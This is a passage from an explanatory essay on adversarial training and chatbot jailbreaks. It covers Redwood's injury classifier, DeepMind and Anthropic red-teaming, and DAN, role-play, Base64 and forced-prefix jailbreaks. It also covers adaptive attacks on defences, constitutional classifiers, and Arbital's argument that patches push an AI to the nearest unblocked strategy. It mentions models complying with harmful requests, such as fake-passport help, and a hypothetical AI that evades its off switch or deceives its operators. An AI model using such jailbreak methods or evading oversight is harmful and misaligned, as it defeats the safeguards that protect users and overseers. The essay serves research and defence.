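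A follow-up analysis found that the classifier had barely learned from the roughly 6,000 adversarial examples that people had written. Redwood tested it on texts from the tool that were not used in training, with an ordinary threshold of 50% instead of the cautious 0.2%. The classifier scored more than 99% of them as harmless, although reviewers had found injuries in most such texts. The cautious threshold had partly hidden this failure because it blocked even texts that the classifier rated almost certainly harmless, such as those with a score of 1%.

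Ziegler offered several explanations, which he labelled as informed speculation:

- **Borderline examples.** Redwood had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. They naturally wrote texts that barely counted. In one, a character says that someone made it look so easy yesterday that she thought she would try it herself, which hints at an earlier throat-slitting. Training on hints like this did not teach the classifier to catch exploding eyes.
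- **Too few rounds.** Redwood updated the classifier only once while it was collecting examples with the final version of the tool. Contractors found simple tactics that worked and kept reusing them. More frequent updates might have blocked those tactics and forced the contractors to look elsewhere.
- **Learning the marks of the attack.** Texts from the rewriting tool may have had a recognisable style. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier becoming wary of that style, without getting better at detecting injuries in general.

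A classifier could fail to learn from the examples and still pick up their style, because with a threshold of 0.2%, a slight increase in a text's score is enough to block it. If Ziegler was right about the style, even the doubled attack time overstates the improvement, because it mostly measures resistance to this one tool.

The tool helped less than Redwood first thought. An informal trial had suggested that it made contractors ten times as productive, but the measured speedup was less than twofold. Finding a failure in the baseline classifier took 13 minutes with the tool and 20 without it, and finding one in the final classifier took 26 minutes with it and 44 without. Ziegler guessed that the tool helped much more with blatant failures, which took a lot of work to construct by hand.

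He thought poor choices in the training process could explain the results, so he did not conclude that adversarial training cannot work. He did take them as evidence against expecting to achieve robustness easily "while making lots of mistakes". Redwood moved on to simpler tasks in which a program could check the answers. His reading is fair for one experiment with a small model, but it is hard to refute, because after any failed attempt a team can say that it should have run more rounds with better examples.

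### Failing to understand and complying with understanding

Ziegler thought the task had a deeper fault, which was that the classifier could fail because it did not understand that a scene involved an injury. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which Jackie has to press a button before a timer runs out, or a crate will crush her legs. The next sentence reports only that the timer ran out. A reader has to connect the two sentences to see the injury, and the classifier failed to. A model could make this mistake even if it were, in Ziegler's phrase, "trying its best". A larger model would make it less often, but that improvement would reveal little about alignment.

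Ziegler wanted to study catastrophes that require competence. An AI that takes over a data centre and feeds its operators false readings has to do many difficult things correctly, which a stupid system will not do by accident. To get closer to such cases, he suggested counting only injuries that the text describes vividly, and training the generator itself to avoid them. A weak model would then almost never fail, and a model able to describe an injury vividly should also be able to learn not to. Ziegler said one of the main reasons for optimism about alignment is that a capable system with the right incentives can avoid a catastrophe by just not causing it.

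In the comments, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope reported giving Thomas's text to GPT-3. When Pope asked directly whether it contained violence or injury, GPT-3 got it wrong, but it found the violence when he had it go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that he wasn't surprised a different model got the text right, because he had written it to defeat Redwood's classifier in particular. He argued that the important question was how easily someone could use the tools to find a failure in the specific model they were attacking. Pope answered that the interesting comparison was between the same model, GPT-3, with and without the step-by-step reasoning.

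They were arguing about different things. Pope had good evidence that a model can fail to use what it understands when it answers immediately, which supports Ziegler's diagnosis. But Thomas's test requires attacking the step-by-step version, which Pope had not done. Pope acknowledged that it would be interesting to see how hard this was. The method was also sensitive to wording, and a slightly different instruction to reason in steps often produced confused answers.

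Chatbots often fail without any such misunderstanding. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning, includes an undisguised request for help with a fake passport. The small open model Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote that making one is a serious offence that can lead to prison, and then explained how to do it.

Such a warning could be a stock phrase that has no effect on what the model does next, so researchers have also looked inside models for signs that they recognise harm. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) separates recognising harm from refusing by adding a question that reverses the usual replies, so that the model should accept if the request is harmful and refuse if it is harmless. A model that merely tends to refuse harmful requests would get this wrong. The paper builds on 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models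 can represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

*HARC* (2026) applies the same distinction to three well-known attacks. It measures how strongly a model's internal activity points in one direction associated with harm and another associated with refusal. DAN, a role-play in which the chatbot supposedly has no restrictions, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact while the model read the prompt. This is a fairly clear case of a model complying with a request it understands to be harmful. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, suppressed the harm signal instead, and CodeAttack, which disguises the request as computer code, suppressed both. With DAN and PAIR, both signals came back strongly as the model wrote its answer, but too late to change its course.

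*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found a similar pattern in diffusion language models, which start with a blank answer and fill it in gradually. Before any word of the answer existed, a detector read the model's internal state and gave a score between 0 and 1. The median score was 0.998 for harmful requests that the model went on to answer and 0.008 for harmless requests that it refused, so the detector was not just picking up a coming refusal. The separation is not perfect, since a tenth of the harmless refusals scored above 0.917.

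PAIR and CodeAttack already suggest that the contrast with Redwood's classifier is not sharp. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that many kinds of jailbreak made a model's internal state look much less like its usual response to a harmful question. These attacks resemble those of the contractors, who disguised injuries until the classifier no longer detected them. Other jailbreaks did not need the disguise, including a role-play jailbreak that succeeded about 97% of the time on the model Qwen 14B although it reduced this resemblance less than others did. It is also uncertain how far any of these internal signals amount to understanding in the ordinary sense, because a detector can pick up a pattern that the model doesn't use.

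A missing refusal also doesn't guarantee a competent answer. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), two variants of a role-play prompt led to refusals at nearly the same rate, 23.6% and 23.7%, but to harmful help 50.5% and 65.8% of the time.

These findings count against part of Ziegler's optimism. He expected failures of understanding to become rarer as models improved, and hoped that capable models could easily avoid the rest. Many jailbroken chatbots can recognise a harmful request and have been trained extensively to refuse it, yet they still comply. Ziegler did make his claim conditional on the right incentives, which present training arguably does not supply. But recognising harm and declining to help have turned out to be separate abilities, and a developer has to train both and ensure that recognising harm leads the model to refuse.

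### Later judgements at Redwood

Redwood's staff have since become more critical of the project. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded around mid-2025, Redwood researchers Buck Shlegeris and Greenblatt discussed what had gone wrong. Shlegeris, a co-author of the paper, said the project went "kind of surprisingly badly". He thought Redwood should have assumed its first attempt would be poor and started with a one-month project. He also regretted how Redwood first presented the project, which he blamed on pressure to look competent while competing with the AI company Anthropic for staff.

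Shlegeris saw a strong resemblance between the experiment and later work on jailbreaks. Redwood had hired people to trick a model, retrained it on their successes, and repeated the process. But the team "didn't think of it as jailbreaking at the time", because it was not yet used to thinking of language models as chatbots and imagined them choosing actions in the world. He said the paper had used a "dumb and fake definition of failure", whereas later work tested whether a model had answered a question it should not answer.

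Ryan Greenblatt thought that in 2022 or 2023, Redwood should perhaps have built something like Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters against jailbreaks. Shlegeris had asked Ethan Perez of Anthropic whether the injury paper had helped with that work, and learned that it had not had much influence. Shlegeris still thought that Redwood's tools for attackers were in some ways more advanced than current ones, although he noted that real attackers do not get a tool that shows them how to lower a classifier's score.

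The project therefore resembled chatbot jailbreaking more in its method than in its purpose. Before ChatGPT existed, Redwood had seen ordinary people, writing English and using no special tools, get past a trained safety filter in 20 minutes. After Redwood trained the filter on thousands of their successful attempts, they still got past it in 44 minutes. Chatbot developers could have taken a useful warning from these figures, but Redwood had collected them with a different attacker in mind, a future AI trying to get something past its own filter.

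## Red teams on real chatbots since 2022

In 2016, the year of Christiano's posts, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) began *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* with that admission and tried to find such oversights automatically. Their study, done mainly at DeepMind, came out in February, and Anthropic published a larger study with human attackers in August. Both preceded ChatGPT, so they belong to the middle period.

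### A chatbot attacked by a language model

DeepMind's target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Nobody had trained this chatbot to refuse. It relied on a written introduction, placed before each conversation, that showed the model how to behave. Its offensive replies were therefore not quite jailbreaks, but the search for them resembled the one Christiano had proposed:

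1. A "red" language model, also based on Gopher, writes a question x.
2. The chatbot writes a reply y.
3. A classifier estimates r(x, y), the probability that the reply is offensive.

In the simplest version, the researchers had the red model list questions to ask someone. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of the half a million questions, or 3.7%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the red model to draw offensive replies more often. The rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the red model had settled on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

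To limit this, the researchers penalised the red model for drifting too far from its original writing style. With a weaker penalty, its questions drew more offensive replies but were less varied. At one setting, the questions were about as effective and as varied as those paid workers had written for an earlier dataset. The automatic search also found things the workers had missed, since 37 of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies did not appear in their dataset.

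Perez and colleagues addressed half of Christiano's minimax problem. They built an adversary that looks for the chatbot's failures but did not retrain the chatbot on what it found. They suggested training the two models together in future, which they thought might greatly increase robustness.

They also compared the company's position with an outside attacker's. The attacker needs only one success, may look for a kind of harm that the company's classifier cannot detect, and can reuse attacks that worked on other models. The company can run far more tests than a customer and can look inside the model. Most importantly, it can find and repair failures before release. This helps little if the repairs don't work, and the study did not test them.

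### Anthropic's 324 crowd workers

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) tested repairs in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They hired 324 US crowd workers to chat with an AI assistant and make it behave badly, and collected 38,961 attacks. Workers picked the more harmful of two possible replies at each turn, then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end.

Anthropic used the workers' choices to train a preference model, which scores replies for harmlessness much as a reward model scores them for quality. It then compared four kinds of assistant, each in three sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters:

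- a plain language model with one example conversation
- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- a model that wrote 16 replies and kept the two that the preference model scored as least harmful
- a model trained with RLHF to score well with the preference model

The experiment was in effect one round of attack and retraining. Workers attacked the model prompted with 14 examples, Anthropic trained new models on the results, and workers then attacked those.

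The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the others showed no such trend. This is limited evidence for retraining, because the measure was the preference model's score, which RLHF had trained the assistant to raise. The workers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size, but those ratings were also unreliable. When reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, agreement was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Choosing from 16 replies gave the most protection, though Ganguli and colleagues thought this was partly because the chosen replies tended to be evasive.

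The 14 examples made no clear difference. This surprised Anthropic because the technique had worked well in earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts. People who could respond to what the model wrote were a harder test than the list.

The study's most relevant finding for ChatGPT is in its limitations section. In informal tests of the models, Anthropic's staff had found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the released data. In one kind, which they called "roleplay attacks", they asked the RLHF model to play a malevolent character, for example by entering a mode named after a notoriously offensive web forum, and the model complied. Three months later, users got past ChatGPT's refusals in much the same way.

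The nearly 39,000 paid attempts did not include a simple method that a few employees found without a formal search. Wei Dai's objection that a red team finds only the weaknesses within its abilities explains part of this, but incentives probably mattered too. Anthropic paid most of the workers for each set of five conversations, and some of them reused one template with different words filled in. Roughly 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on code.

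The role-play passage deserves more credit than most earlier writing because it describes the mechanism and shows it working on a model trained with RLHF. But Ganguli and colleagues were reporting what they had observed, and they did not predict how easily the public would find the same thing.

### The dispute of December 2022

Yudkowsky took ChatGPT's first day as evidence that OpenAI had nobody who was really creative about breaking things, let alone as creative as the whole internet, though he wrote that the company probably thought it was trying hard at precautions. He was applying the argument of his 2017 dialogue on the security mindset to a real company.

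Christiano, who no longer worked at OpenAI, thought Yudkowsky had badly misunderstood the situation. He guessed fairly confidently that OpenAI's staff knew people could get inappropriate answers out of the model. The attacks weren't hard to find, and the launch post had warned that the model would sometimes comply with harmful instructions. He also thought releasing the model with weak protections made sense, because people could find the same information with a search engine, and someone who has to coax an answer out of a chatbot has clearly gone looking for it. He thought OpenAI lacked a strategy that worked, and that more talent for breaking things would not provide one. He worried that if Yudkowsky was wrong about what AI companies knew, they would take his larger warnings less seriously.

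Yudkowsky doubted that anyone at OpenAI had written down a prediction, or at least one precise enough to be proved wrong. He said companies that want credit for foresight should record their expectations before release, in enough detail that they would be pleasantly surprised if the model turned out less vulnerable. Better still, they could publish hashes of their best attacks. A hash would not reveal the attack, but once users had found it, the company could publish the original text and anyone could check that it matched the hash.

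He later said his impression came partly from ChatGPT denying abilities that it had. He assumed that its trainers had taught it these denials because they believed them. Christiano thought it more likely that its training had included a few accurate denials, and that the model then produced similar ones about things it could do.

Yudkowsky's standard is a good one, but nobody in the argument had met it. The launch post's "sometimes" would also have been true of a model that failed once a month. Yudkowsky's own 2017 remark about adversaries on the internet was no more precise.

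Other participants disagreed about what Anthropic's study implied. One had read the released attacks and found even the most successful ones rather tame compared with what people were getting from ChatGPT. This participant argued that a few hundred workers could not replace the internet's many users. Another replied that Anthropic's staff had found role-play attacks anyway, so internal testing was enough to discover that kind of weakness.

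The reply is the stronger argument on whether a company could have known. It makes Christiano's guess plausible, since OpenAI's staff could have found the role-play method as easily as Anthropic's did. But it does not show that they did, or that they expected so many methods to work on the first day.

If Christiano was right, the episode also raises a difficulty for his 2016 proposal. OpenAI would have known about the failures but been unable to train them away, a case his 2^N example doesn't cover.

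People close to the work still expected progress. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on ChatGPT at OpenAI, thought that making a model resist jailbreaks, at least well enough for practical purposes, would be easier than stopping it from making things up. He still expected it to be challenging, because developers would need strong attacks to train on. Christiano also expected a solution, but he hoped that simple attempts would fail first, so that researchers would have to develop methods that might also work against an AI's deliberate treachery.

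### Scott Alexander's argument about control

Scott Alexander, the blogger who had written about Redwood's project the month before, saw ChatGPT as a larger, public version of the same experiment. OpenAI badly wanted a chatbot that journalists could not trick into offensive statements, but it failed despite having some of the smartest people in the world and the best techniques they knew. Alexander concluded that the leading AI companies could not control their own systems. He thought this should worry even people who didn't care about rude chatbots, because researchers he had talked to admitted that they had no better technique ready for more powerful systems.

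Alexander overstated the similarity by describing Redwood's method as RLHF, when Redwood had trained a separate filter on labelled examples. His conclusion also goes further than the evidence. The jailbreaks showed that OpenAI could not control what ChatGPT did for a determined user, but they did not show it acting against everyone's wishes, and he thought ChatGPT was not intelligent enough to plan a way around its training.

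He expected OpenAI to train away the failures the public had found and probably to solve its immediate public relations problem. In a few months or years, the company might reach the usual level of computer security, at which an intelligence agency and a few obsessives can break a product but everyone else uses it as intended. He thought this approach would no longer be enough once a single failure could be disastrous. He also doubted that more intelligent models would be much safer just because they understood their developers' wishes better, though he had heard rumours that they did a little better.

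The first of these forecasts began to come true within days of the release, when at least one user found that prompts copied word for word from the early reports no longer worked.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A developer can block a known prompt without making the next one much harder to find. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the published attack success rate was near zero. When the researchers designed attacks to suit each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

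Of the 12 defences, the three that trained a model on existing attacks were the closest to what chatbot developers do when they retrain on reported jailbreaks. One of these was Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and the adaptive attack beat it on every request in the test. Another was a defence against prompt injections. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

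Nasr and colleagues recognised the pattern from earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks did not protect a model from new ones. Adversarial training had achieved meaningful robustness only when the attacks were optimised afresh as the model changed, and even then only against the types of attack used in training. Christiano's 2016 procedure restarts the search after every failure, so the result counts more against the common shortcut of training on a fixed set of attacks than against his proposal. It also fits Ziegler's suspicion that Redwood had updated its classifier too rarely.

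The researchers ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 69% for an automated search. This is good evidence for Dai's point that one attacker can miss what another finds.

The study does not show how much work a successful attack takes. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and asked only whether each defence could hold. They also tested each defence by itself, whereas a company can combine several.

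OpenAI has since tried something much closer to the 2016 game. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns to attack while a varied group of models learns to defend. The attacker earns a reward when a valid attack succeeds, while a defender must both resist the attack and complete its task, so it cannot earn rewards by refusing everything. OpenAI used about as much computing power on this attacker as on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent GPT-5 models.

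In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of tricks, as DeepMind's red model had in 2022. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied.

OpenAI then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6. In a test based on scenarios not used in training, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, and more often against every earlier model in the comparison. On other sets of unfamiliar or especially strong attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attempts, depending on the set.

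The 4% figure is encouraging but hard to interpret. In that test, GPT-5.6 faced the same attacker that had produced its training data, so it may have learned to recognise that attacker's style, as Ziegler suspected of Redwood's classifier. GPT-5.6 did resist every attack in a set that people had written for a 2025 contest, but that set was fixed, and Nasr and colleagues had shown how misleading fixed sets can be. However, the 4% test left out the extra protections around OpenAI's products, so a real attacker should have a harder time.

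Most of this evidence also concerns prompt injection. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, and Wallace and colleagues wrote that robustness "remains far from solved". The project is the best test of Christiano's game so far, but it provides much less evidence about whether a user can talk a chatbot out of a refusal.

### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has a red team that looks for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work across a range of malicious requests to a given model. AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the team had found one in every system it had tested.

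In some cases, this took much longer than before. The report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. That is about a fortyfold increase, or between five and six doublings, compared with the single doubling Redwood achieved on its much smaller problem.

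Christiano had told Dai that he hoped to make bad inputs steadily harder to find, and here developers had done so. Retraining accounts for only part of the improvement, which UK AISI linked to several measures, including new kinds of safety training, separate monitoring of conversations, and faster fixes once someone finds a universal jailbreak.

Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team said that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Companies had put more work into defending against biological misuse. It may also be easier to defend against, because blocking requests with few innocent uses inconveniences fewer people.

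More capable models were not reliably safer. UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack, and found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The effort a company put into its defences seemed to matter much more. These findings fit Alexander's doubt about intelligence reasonably well.

The differences between companies persisted in 2026. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. In July, the safety research group FAR.AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than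 $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking.

Alexander's forecast about ordinary computer security has therefore come true for some chatbots on some subjects. Breaking the best-defended ones can take an expert most of a working day, and a beginner would presumably need far longer, but an attacker can choose a chatbot with weaker defenses.

### Filters around the chatbot

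Some of the strongest protection on dangerous subjects comes from separate classifiers, which don't change the chatbot's own training. Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), has one classifier for what the user writes and another for what the chatbot answers. The name refers to a "constitution", a set of written rules for which content is permitted and which is restricted. The version Anthropic tested covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

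Like Redwood's injury filter, this design screens text from outside and leaves the generating model unchanged, so it resembles that filter more than a chatbot trained to refuse. A filter doesn't have to be helpful or take part in the conversation. When a chatbot has to refuse by itself, the attacker is talking to the model that makes the decision. Filters require the attacker to get a useful answer from the chatbot while keeping both the question and the answer from looking forbidden. A good result for filters is therefore weak evidence that developers have learned to train chatbots that refuse reliably.

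Anthropic offered rewards to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes like this. Participants had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody found an attack that got answers to most of the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

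The participants attacked an early version of the classifiers, which Anthropic later improved and checked with automated tests. The new version increased refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing power to run. Redwood's filter had rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but comparing the two somewhat overstates Anthropic's advantage, because Redwood's stories were full of fights and accidents, while most chatbot users never mention anything close to a nerve agent.

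A second generation followed in January 2026, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. A probe, which is a detector that needs very little compute, reads the chatbot's internal activity during every conversation. If the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the exchange to a more powerful classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. Redwood's filter could judge only the finished text, whereas the probe's use of internal activity is closer to the transparency that Hubinger had called for in 2019. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach the company had tested, and no universal jailbreak so far.

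Filters meant to catch prompt injections can fail too. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and their automated attack got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. These were mostly small classifiers, and the attacker could see how suspicious each attempt had looked, which an ordinary user cannot. In February 2026, however, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, including ones with strong classifiers. The institute advised developers to keep trying to break their own safeguards, as Christiano had recommended in 2016.

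## Patching unwanted behaviour case by case

Companies now fix known jailbreaks faster, but Yudkowsky warned in the mid-2010s that fixing an AI's bad behaviour one case at a time tends to move the problem to a similar case.

### The best option left after a ban

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* considers an AI that ranks everything it could do by a score U and picks the option X with the highest score. The programmers dislike X, so they write a penalty P, meant to cover X and everything like it. The AI now picks the option x that maximises

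U(x) − P(x).

If the penalty is large enough, the AI drops every penalised option and takes the best of the rest. That is likely to be a near copy of the unwanted behaviour X that the penalty doesn't cover, because options that closely resemble X often share whatever made X score highest. Suppose X scores 100, a near copy scores 98, and the harmless behaviour the programmers wanted scores 10. A penalty of 100 on X lowers its score to 0, and the AI switches to the near copy.

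The page illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers then give it more computing power, and it learns enough about the world to think of giving people heroin. Arbital assumes the programmers notice each plan in time and can still edit the AI.

| What the programmers penalise | What the AI plans next |
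|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Giving people cocaine |
| The AI giving people any drug on the list of prohibited drugs | Inventing a drug that is not on the list |
| The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people | Building a separate machine to administer heroin |
| Any machine forcing heroin on people | Paying people to administer heroin |
| Anyone giving people such drugs against their will, except in the better parts of psychiatric hospitals | Advertising to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily |
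| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Helping landladies with the garbage again |

All seems well after the last patch, but the AI keeps becoming more capable until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. It then thinks of altering human brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

The AI's growing range of options matters as much as the penalties. Each time the AI settles on an unwanted behaviour, the programmers add a penalty for it to the AI's score, and the AI's behaviour then looks acceptable. Once the AI can think of more options, it settles on a new behaviour that differs from the old one just enough to escape the penalty. A patch can therefore pass every test at one level of ability and fail at the next.

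Arbital lists three conditions for this to happen. The AI must be searching for options that meet some criterion. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list every option similar to a banned one, which rules out noughts and crosses. And the programmers must be unable to define exactly what they want, unlike in chess, where the rules define a win.

Similarly, in a naval wargame tournament in the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko found that damaged warships could swap places with ships held in reserve as fuel tenders. The organisers changed the rules to make this less useful. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole let a fleet stay agile by sinking its own damaged ships.

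In the comments on the Arbital page, Christiano agreed with the basic argument but doubted the problem would trouble sensible developers. He thought a design that maximises something and adds improvised penalties was "totally doomed", so he expected them to build something else. In a sense, chatbot developers did so, because RLHF trains models on human ratings and needs no handwritten list of penalties.

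However, the page also discusses learning from examples, and argues that a set of cases people have labelled as unwanted would probably not cover every way an option can be bad. For instance, "poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules is extremely irregular. This passage is much closer than the heroin story to how developers train refusals, and it deserves more credit as a prediction.

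### Patch resistance and Armstrong's reply

Yudkowsky called a difficulty patch-resistant if simple fixes only make it reappear somewhere else. He did not mean that it was unsolvable. He traced most alleged cases to one of two sources:

- **Instrumental convergence.** Many different goals call for the same means. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, so if programmers block one way of disabling its off switch, it has the same reason to try another.
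- **Complexity of value.** What people want is complicated, and the option that scores best on a simple rule is usually not the one they would choose. Correcting the rule moves its best-scoring option to some other odd place.

Complexity of value is the more relevant source for jailbreaks. The line between acceptable and harmful requests is complicated, and a chatbot can give out a forbidden recipe without having a goal of its own.

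Yudkowsky also described how a long series of patches can end. Early AI researchers tried to write logical rules for situations such as a burglar alarm that both burglars and earthquakes can set off, but they had to keep adding special cases. Later researchers handled such situations compactly with causal models, which represent what causes what. On this view, patches multiply when a method can't represent the structure of the problem.

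In 2017, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested that an AI might learn general rules from individual patches. He imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its programmers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, then add red vases and black ones with enamel. Armstrong proposed that the robot should infer from these patches that it shouldn't break any vases. Ideally, an AI would also infer restrictions quite unlike any on the list, such as not imprisoning small children. He left open whether this could work, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

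One commenter was optimistic because neural networks often generalise well to unseen examples. A rule that protects only white vases is more complicated than one that protects all vases, so a learner that prefers simple rules should find the general one. Another replied that this helps only when the unwanted rule is more complicated than the intended one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be a simpler rule than the one they hoped to teach. A version of this problem later appeared in chatbot training.

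### Fixes and new jailbreaks in 2023

For months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI blocked jailbreak prompts and users wrote new ones. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) tested four versions of the DAN role-play that users had written by early March 2023. Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, version 7.0 in 196, version 8.6 in 197, and version 9.0 in all 200. The study attributes the older versions' lower success rates to OpenAI gradually recognising and blocking them.

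*Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreaks shared online, followed the same contest over a longer period. It tested prompts from the main online communities on three official versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. The prompts succeeded 69% of the time on the March version, 67% on the June version and only 10% on the November version. The most effective prompt's success rate fell from almost 100% to 48%.

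This was a large improvement, but OpenAI seems to have achieved it by detecting familiar prompts. When the researchers put "what is 1 + 1" inside one of the prompts that no longer worked, the November version refused to answer. The average known jailbreak prompt had become less effective than asking a forbidden question plainly. The model still answered 42% of the study's forbidden questions when the researchers asked them without a jailbreak, partly because it hardly restricted some of the topics, such as political lobbying.

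The researchers then made small changes to the prompts. Putting typos in 10% of the words raised the most effective prompt's success rate from 48% to 86%. Translating that prompt into Chinese and back raised the rate to 60%. On average, they needed fewer than ten rewordings of a prompt to beat its original score. Three less popular prompts worked more than 80% of the time without any changes.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on the website Jailbreak Chat to reconstruct how popular jailbreak prompts replaced one another. The votes measure popularity, so they do not show how much OpenAI's fixes contributed to this turnover.

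### Who looks for the neighbouring case

The typo experiment is a very good example of a near neighbour. It also shows how the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument could have been wrong about chatbots. If GPT-3.5 had learned from the known prompts to refuse the same request in any disguise, rewording those prompts would not have worked.

The argument was less accurate about who would look for a way around each patch. In Arbital's heroin story the AI does, whereas with ChatGPT the users did. The reasoning still works if we treat the users as the optimizer. They rank prompts by how well they work, OpenAI blocks some, and they move to the best ones left. But a chatbot helping someone with a letter isn't trying to get around its own refusals, so a gap in them does no harm until somebody looks for it. The developer can also keep patching indefinitely, while the programmers in the story eventually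 lose the ability to.

Users can also get past a patch with a prompt very different from the blocked one. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried 28 attacks on 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-team material. One role-play prompt worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Claude even refused a harmless request in the same role-play. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other attack got an answer from Claude. Some of these attacks, such as writing the request in code, have little in common with role-play.

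Arbital's remedy was to let an AI act only within approved categories, instead of allowing everything except banned ones. That would suit a chatbot that only answers questions about train times, but most of a general assistant's value lies in handling requests that no one thought to approve in advance.

### Why a fix covers so little

In December 2022, someone asked under Mowshowitz's post why companies found it so hard to keep a chatbot off certain subjects. Yudkowsky conjectured that a network has to learn complicated, general abilities to predict much of the internet's text, and that later training could either dismantle such an ability or add a small rule against using it in particular situations. He argued that the rule is much simpler to learn, so the network probably learns it first and keeps the ability. He added that nobody understood the inside of a network well enough to check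 this.

The questioner pointed out that people censor themselves in much the same way but can still think about a forbidden subject. It was unclear why this works so much better in people. One possible reason was that networks need far more examples than people do, and developers have much more text for teaching abilities than for teaching what to censor.

Wei and colleagues proposed and tested two mechanisms, one of which they called competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict. For example, the attacker can tell the model to begin its answer with enthusiastic agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training discourages the model from refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written this, a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation.

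This attack worked on 22% of the requests to GPT-4. When the researchers had the model begin with "Hello!" instead, it worked on 6%. Another attack, which forbade apologies and the usual words of refusal, worked on 25%. When they reversed those rules, the attack never worked.

The conflict is present in the training formula itself. The version of RLHF that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and on which GPT-4 builds, maximises roughly

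reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) − γ × (error in predicting ordinary text).

The positive numbers β and γ weight the last two terms, which help preserve the model's abilities while it learns to earn reward. These terms also pull the model back toward one that will continue almost any text.

The other mechanism, mismatched generalization, occurs when a model has abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. GPT-4 and Claude had learned to read Base64, a way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols, but their safety training probably contained few harmful requests in that form. Encoding the request and asking for an encoded answer worked on 34% of the requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude. It worked on only 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because the model couldn't follow the encoded text.

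Arbital had described this pattern well. As the model became more capable, its range of options grew, and the existing safeguards did not cover the new options. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

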